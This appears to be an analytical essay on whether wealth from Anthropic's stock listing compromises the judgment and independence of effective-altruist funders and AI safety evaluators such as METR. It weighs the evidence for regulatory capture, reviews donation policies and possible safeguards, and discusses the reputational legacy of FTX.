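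Rowe wrote his essay from inside the movement. In 2022 he had drafted but never published a criticism of the campaign of Carrick Flynn, a congressional candidate backed by Bankman-Fried's money. He felt then that easy funding was lowering the movement's standards, and by the spring of 2026 he felt the same way again. He had been offered jobs that paid far more than he needed and had no clear benefit to the world. People told him that moving to San Francisco would multiply his influence by between 10 and 1,000. He wrote that many of his acquaintances now spent more time trying to influence Anthropic's staff than working out how to do good.

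He conceded that the new money would probably do good overall and that he saw nothing like the corruption of the FTX period. He wrote that perhaps he just fitted in less well than before. His essay is good evidence of how the change felt to one committed member, but it only weakly supports the claim that the movement's judgment has become worse.

Several commenters agreed that the community took conflicts of interest too lightly. One found the usual examples of corruption unconvincing. This commenter said that people who regretted helping to make AI more capable mostly reported that they had disagreed with their leaders all along but thought leaving would be worse, and that others had never been very worried about extinction. Someone replied that intelligent people whose judgment money had distorted would also have good explanations, so anyone who looked only for obvious cases would miss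 most of the real ones.

Stock (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism's big payday* that utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best overall consequences, in practice often lets people persuade themselves that "self-serving actions are for the general good". Her examples are mansions and expensive vegan restaurants, which some in the movement supposedly justified as ways to attract rich donors. Scharpf (2026) makes a similar accusation in *How Silicon Valley uses 'effective altruism' for moral laundering*.

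Stock has found a real weakness in arguments that depend on distant consequences. They contain many uncertain estimates, and a person can nudge each one slightly in a convenient direction. But the philosophy behind them also demands a lot of people who take it seriously. Rowe, a utilitarian, complains that the movement no longer asks enough of him. He used the reasoning Stock distrusts to apply a useful test. He imagined the tempting jobs paying only his present salary, or offering no access to power, and they lost all their appeal.

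### Telling bias from honest agreement

Favourable opinions among Anthropic's shareholders prove very little, because people who already trusted the company were more likely to join it or invest in it. Bias is also hard to see in the decisions that matter most. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell who works at Anthropic and is married to its president, has said that if he ran an AI company, he would stop if a system could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If the signs were unclear, he would ask what a pause could achieve. He called that a difficult political judgment, and both an honest person and someone protecting a fortune could decide it either way.

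Records from before the money arrived are more informative, which makes the 2021 employee's written commitments valuable, although they leave room for interpretation. For example, he wrote that he would leave over a "severe or willful violation" of Anthropic's safety policy. A critic told him that the company had somewhat willfully left a convenient misunderstanding of the policy uncorrected, but didn't consider that a severe violation either.

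Acting against one's financial interest is better evidence of sincerity than words are. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months, two months before his shares would have vested. His resignation is strong evidence that he meant his warning about extinction, but no evidence that those who stayed are corrupt, and Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to outlast its competitors. Several Anthropic employees have signed a call to prohibit superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists agree that developers can build it safely. Tallinn's published funding priorities have included speed limits on AI development and a global off-switch, either of which could hurt his investments. A critic thought companies could evade these measures too easily, but someone protecting his shares would be unlikely to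 propose them.

The best evidence would come from people who do similar jobs but have different amounts at stake. Anthropic could pay some safety evaluators entirely in cash, at the same total value, and check whether they flag more problems than colleagues who hold shares. Carlsmith has considered cash pay for safety staff, but to reduce the conflict rather than to measure it. The end of the lockup will offer a rougher test. If employees who sell most of their shares become noticeably more critical of Anthropic than those who keep them, and both groups held similar views before, equity was probably affecting their judgment more than Thomas believes.

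## Independence and reputation of the organisations that take the money

An organisation is independent of a funder if it can publish findings, or back policies, that would hurt that funder, even if it never needs to. An auditor who finds clean accounts every year is still independent, provided a bad report wouldn't put the auditor out of business.

The organisations that take the money can, as a whole, lose their independence even if no donor ever tells one of them what to do or say. Suppose two groups ask Anthropic's employees for money. One tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and the other campaigns for a law against training larger ones. Most employees who believe in their work will prefer the first. The second group shrinks, and people starting new groups notice which kind of proposal got funded. Donors who are too busy to choose ask an adviser, who probably knows the same people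 and shares their outlook. After a few years, most of the surviving groups are ones that suit the donors.

### Judging the company that made the donors rich

The FTX money created only a slight conflict of interest for EA groups, because judging cryptocurrency exchanges was never part of their work. In a 2025 discussion, someone estimated that Anthropic shares held by people sympathetic to EA might be worth $5 billion to $30 billion or more. Another participant replied that this gave the movement a conflict of interest. The participant already didn't consider effective altruists a credible source on cryptocurrency or on Asana, Moskovitz's software company, but those subjects, unlike AI safety, were not part of the movement's core work. People might go easy on Anthropic, be especially hard on its rival OpenAI, or tilt policy proposals in Anthropic's favour. Grant seekers might hold back criticism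 even if their funders wouldn't have punished them for it.

The same participant argued that a known conflict of interest shifts the burden of proof. A sensible outsider who learns of the funding will discount what EA groups say about AI until those groups show that the money hasn't influenced them. That is hard to show in a technical field that changes every month, and companies such as OpenAI would have every reason to draw attention to the conflict if people started listening to EA more.

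An organisation's funding matters more when readers cannot check its claims. Anyone can check the reasoning behind a proposed law, or repeat a test whose method and data are public, whoever paid for it. They cannot do this when a verdict relies on confidential evidence. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR still published its main conclusions and disclosed the redactions, but readers have to take much of the assessment on trust, which makes METR's funding more important.

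### The capture argument and its tests

In a March 2026 essay, a member of the movement described more fully how the money could weaken oversight. The essay called the danger a form of regulatory capture, in which a watchdog comes to serve the industry it watches.

The essay's argument starts with what has already happened. EA ranked AI among the world's most important problems, which drew sympathetic people into AI companies, and Anthropic's success made them rich. The essay predicts that their money will return, through EA's own funds and advisers, to the groups that examine AI companies. Transformer reported that Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision of Anthropic's safety policy in February, has acknowledged that employees could become a major source of donations for nonprofits that might review the company. The essay argues that these groups will lose the capacity to reach conclusions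 that threaten their donors. It counts a group as captured once it has lost that capacity, even if nobody has needed it yet.

The essay's main analogy is a drug company that funds the institute that evaluates its drugs. The arrangement is unsound even if the drugs work and the researchers are honest, because the institute would struggle to report that a drug had failed. The essay also cites medical courses that favour their sponsors' products, and tobacco research that delayed agreement that smoking is harmful, through what it emphasised as well as through false claims.

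A drug company, though, is one donor with one interest, while Anthropic has more than 5,000 employees who disagree about many things, including its safety policy. The essay's author said the weakest step in the argument was the one from employees' separate preferences to capture. The author answered that employees need only agree enough to shape the field, and that shared friends, information, advisers and stock would produce that agreement. A reader added that much of the agreement begins at hiring, because people who doubt the company rarely join it. Even so, nobody has shown that employees agree on denying money to critics.

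Bias is harder to detect in research on extinction risk than in drug research. A second drug trial can expose bias in the first, but no equivalent experiment is possible for human extinction. The field therefore has to judge much of its work by the opinions of recognised experts, many of whom work at AI companies or at groups with the same funders.

The author admitted that money from other sources could solve the problem. Governments were spending more on AI safety, and foundations outside EA, such as Hewlett, MacArthur and Sloan, had begun to fund work on it. The author also didn't know what safeguards EA funders already had. The author offered three predictions that people could check within five years.

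| Prediction | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic-derived money exceeds 40% of AI safety nonprofits' funding | No reliable baseline, and most of the shares are still locked up |
| Groups that have recommended binding limits on AI development see below-average funding growth | No published comparison |
| METR grows more slowly than evaluators aligned with Anthropic, unless it finds substantial government or non-industry money | METR has found both kinds of money, but how much is unclear |

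The 40% line may be easy to cross. Anthropic-derived money would have to equal two-thirds of everything else the field receives. If other donors gave $300 million a year, the line would be reached at $200 million, about 0.3% of what the employees' pledges and the company match were worth at the listing price. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, linked $40 billion a year of possible new giving to two stock market listings, and Anthropic's has now happened. Any grants that Good Ventures, the field's largest funder, pays for from its founders' Anthropic stake also count as Anthropic-derived.

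The author promised to admit error if non-industry sources supplied more than half of the field's funding and its findings led to binding constraints on Anthropic. But a field with 45% Anthropic money and 55% non-industry money would show the author's first sign of capture and also pass the funding half of the test for health. Binding constraints also depend on legislators, who can ignore an independent report. Comparing how donors with and without AI shares treat the same groups would reveal more.

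### Advocates of a pause

Groups that want to stop or slow AI development expect to receive little Anthropic money. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has publicly said that Coefficient Giving denies her group money "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient, reported her accusation. It thought that Evitable, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and groups that lobby for less regulation were also unlikely to receive much Anthropic money.

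Elmore's explanation could account for the missing grant, but Coefficient's staff may simply think public campaigns for a pause do little good. Not all funders with AI shares avoid the subject. Tallinn, for example, is interested in speed limits on AI development.

A subtler obstacle arises when an adviser serves several donors. The adviser might send one client's money to a pause campaign and ask a client at Anthropic to fund what that money would otherwise have supported. The Anthropic client could feel they had indirectly paid for the campaign. To avoid that complaint, the adviser might stop recommending such campaigns to anyone, including clients who own no AI shares.

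People in the field were still publicly criticising Anthropic in November 2026, when its employees were about to become rich and the hope of money should have been most likely to keep critics quiet. The day before trading began, the Center for AI Safety signed a public statement against the company, and its *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) accused Anthropic of a "reckless attempt" to build self-improving AI and consolidate power. More than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day of the debut. Nolan's *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (2026) reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said many researchers he knew considered Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed.

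Adler co-founded Guidelight, which sets safety benchmarks for AI companies. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), a critique published the same day as Nolan's article, used Guidelight to illustrate how closely evaluators are connected to AI companies and EA charities. Guidelight's other founder, Page Hedley, had worked for OpenAI and for the EA-aligned adviser Longview Philanthropy. Those connections evidently didn't stop Adler from attacking Anthropic. But counting open critics misses any groups that decided to say nothing, because they leave no record.

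### What recipients accept and refuse

METR has tightened its rules on donations as the money has come closer. Barnes, its founder, once wrote that it was open to gifts from employees of AI companies, as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. By March 2026 METR had told Transformer that it refused money from AI companies, their executives and people it worked with directly on major risk decisions, and that in practice it was stricter than that. METR says it now accepts no donations "made by or at the direction of" employees of frontier AI companies. The words "at the direction of" matter because so much of the employees' stock will pass through donor-advised funds.

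The rule covers employees but not shareholders. METR's published supporters include individuals from Jane Street, which bought some of FTX's Anthropic stake. METR has also received money on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which Tallinn makes many of his grants. Its other supporters include the Pew and Packard foundations and the UK government's AI Security Institute, so the argument that METR depends on Anthropic wealth is weak. But METR also uses large amounts of free computing from the companies it evaluates.

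Other recipients set different limits. Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, does paid work for AI companies. Its *Our funding* lists several projects for OpenAI, evaluations for xAI and a small pilot for Anthropic, and says that Epoch does not lobby for policies. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which publishes Transformer, refuses donations from frontier AI companies and their employees. In March, Transformer found no published policy on employees' gifts at the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI or MIRI. The Center for AI Safety attacked Anthropic eight months later, which suggests that a group without a policy may still be willing to criticise AI companies, but outsiders still cannot tell how much of its income such criticism puts at risk.

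Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. It requires that evaluators hold no equity in the company they evaluate and don't depend on it financially. An evaluator that relied on matched donations from Anthropic's employees could hardly meet this standard. The employees' own donations are private gifts, but under the company's three-for-one match for longer-serving employees, three-quarters of the money would come from Anthropic.

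### Possible safeguards

Disclosure is the easiest remedy. In December 2025 someone proposed that groups publish how much of their money comes from people who work at a frontier AI company or keep much of their wealth in AI shares. A reply called this the bare minimum. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) shows why the details of disclosure matter, using a checklist from the AI Evaluator Forum, an alliance of twelve research organisations. Evaluators must state on the checklist whether they work for the company while they assess it. In METR's assessment of Anthropic the answer was no, although one evaluator was discussing a job there, according to METR disclosures cited by Bak-Coleman. The scientific journal PNAS, by comparison, asks about competing interests over the previous 48 months. The checklist also doesn't require evaluators to disclose their donors'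 stakes in AI companies.

It does require them to disclose a competitor's stake. OpenAI announced in November that Goodfire would be one of the assessors working inside the company, and Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025. Bak-Coleman found no evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire. Still, the investment creates a temptation to be harder on OpenAI than on Anthropic, as the 2025 discussion predicted.

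The participant who raised the burden of proof also suggested a firewall between donors with Anthropic ties and the grantmakers who spend their money. This would stop donors from vetoing a grant to a critic, but it wouldn't change what the grantmakers believe, and they would still know where next year's money was coming from.

Refusing donations from AI insiders, as METR does, protects a sensitive group better than capping them, but it is expensive. Barnes said that METR competes with AI companies for researchers and that fundraising limits how many it can hire. Capping the share of income that comes from AI insiders costs less, although under METR's old limit of half, losing those donors could have been ruinous. A group with a 10% cap could offend all of them, lose their donations and survive on modest reserves.

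Long guaranteed grants would let groups take more of the money. If a donor has irrevocably promised five years of support, the recipient can publish an unwelcome report in the second year without losing funding before renewal. The December 2025 proposal also suggested independent protection against non-renewal, perhaps a neutral panel that would have to approve the end of a grant. This would make it harder for donors to punish recipients, but donors could still give first grants only to groups they like. The proposer therefore wanted other donors to pay for critical examinations of AI safety work, especially work that might have been influenced by AI money.

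None of these measures deals with access, which Anthropic can withdraw even from an evaluator that takes none of its money. Partly for this reason, the opinion piece *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not one. It also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that METR works in a building that hosts some of them. A law that guaranteed evaluators access would help more than another donations policy. There are also better ways to fund evaluators. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic, when it hired the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, said that pooled or government money would be preferable.

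### From FTX's disgrace to Anthropic's

An organisation can lose its reputation even if its judgment is unaffected. When Bankman-Fried, the movement's best advertisement for earning to give, turned out to be a fraud, the news site Vox accused the movement of enabling him, and EA was "nearly discredited", according to Dina (2026) in *Tech IPOs could deliver tens of billions to effective-altruist philanthropy*. The lasting damage is harder to measure. In 2025 one person in the movement guessed that perhaps only a fifth of people in technology had heard of EA. Another replied, also giving an impression, that many people in AI disliked it, partly because of Bankman-Fried.

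Lewars advised the movement against tying a fund to one person or one industry. The FTX Future Fund carried the company's name, so every grant announcement also advertised FTX. Gifts from Anthropic employees don't carry the company's name, but that offers little protection if journalists already know where the money comes from. In February, Sam Anschell, a Coefficient employee, urged groups to expect more press attention and to invest in "high-integrity conduct" beforehand.

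In the autumn, Scharpf noted in a commentary for Fortune that Netflix had released *The Altruists*, a drama about Bankman-Fried and his colleague Caroline Ellison, on the day Anthropic's shares began trading. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, called Bankman-Fried the most infamous effective altruist and treated him as a sign of how the movement helps rich people excuse their arrogance. Both are opinion pieces, and neither offers evidence that Anthropic's donors have done anything comparable to what Bankman-Fried did.

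Partisan writers have used Bankman-Fried to attack AI regulation. In *Sam Bankman-Fried Is the Spiritual (and Financial) Godfather of Anthropic AI*, the conservative commentator Strom (2026) argued that the groups calling for AI safety rules were a "clan" with shared financial interests. Strom quoted posts by the Innovation Council that relayed a claim that Dario Amodei was copying Bankman-Fried's tactics to win a "regulatory monopoly". Bankman-Fried led an early Anthropic funding round, but Jaan Tallinn led the first. Bankman-Fried also asked Congress for regulation, which is legal and common, but he went to prison for taking customers' money.

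Bass (2026) claimed on X that METR depended on more than $7.7 billion of Anthropic stock held by Good Ventures, and called for a congressional investigation. The figure is unconfirmed, and METR's published list of supporters doesn't name Good Ventures. Bass believes the money is used to pay people to exaggerate the danger of AI, while Gyges worries that METR is too close to Anthropic to restrain it. Even a proven conflict of interest wouldn't show which of them was right, because it wouldn't show which way METR was biased.

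### Anthropic's distance from effective altruism

Anthropic already behaves as though its association with effective altruism could harm its reputation, just as a scandal at Anthropic might harm the movement's. Dario Amodei said in 2023 that he wasn't an effective altruist, though he was "very sympathetic to a lot of it". In 2025 Daniela Amodei told Wired that she was no expert on effective altruism and had the impression that it was "a bit of an outdated term". Shultz contrasts this with the 2017 website for Daniela Amodei's wedding to Karnofsky, which said that they were both excited about effective altruism.

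Many in the movement were annoyed. One called her answer dishonest and suggested she could simply have said that many people at Anthropic are motivated by EA principles. This person also trusted the company less to be honest when more was at stake. An Anthropic employee who identifies with the movement agreed that the quotations were misleading on their own, but thought it hard to look good when a journalist searches years of statements for the most damaging ones. The employee also pointed out that many of Anthropic's fiercest opponents come from EA.

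The critics have the better case, if only for practical reasons. Reporters can find a wedding website in minutes, and a connection looks worse if someone has played it down than if they disclosed it themselves. EA groups that take Anthropic money will have to persuade outsiders that they are open about their conflicts of interest, and evasive answers from their donors make that harder.

### The cost of refusing lawful money

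Refusing the money would also do harm. After Transformer's report appeared, one reader asked why anyone would worry about billions of dollars going to carefully vetted charities that could save millions of lives. The philosopher Peter Singer told the Associated Press that the new wealth was a "once-in-a-lifetime" opportunity to reduce extreme poverty. At roughly $5,000 for each life saved, a common estimate for the best malaria charities, $10 billion would save two million people. Costs would rise as the cheapest opportunities ran out, but even a tenth of that benefit would be 200,000 lives, an enormous loss to accept for a cleaner reputation.

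This reply works well for malaria charities, which have no opinion of Anthropic to suppress. It also has support from Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher and harsh critic of EA, who told Transformer that Anthropic's employees could have a real impact on human well-being. The reply works badly for evaluators, whose reports are useful only if people believe them. An evaluator can turn down $10 million from Anthropic's staff without depriving any children of bed nets, because the donors can give that money to a malaria charity instead.
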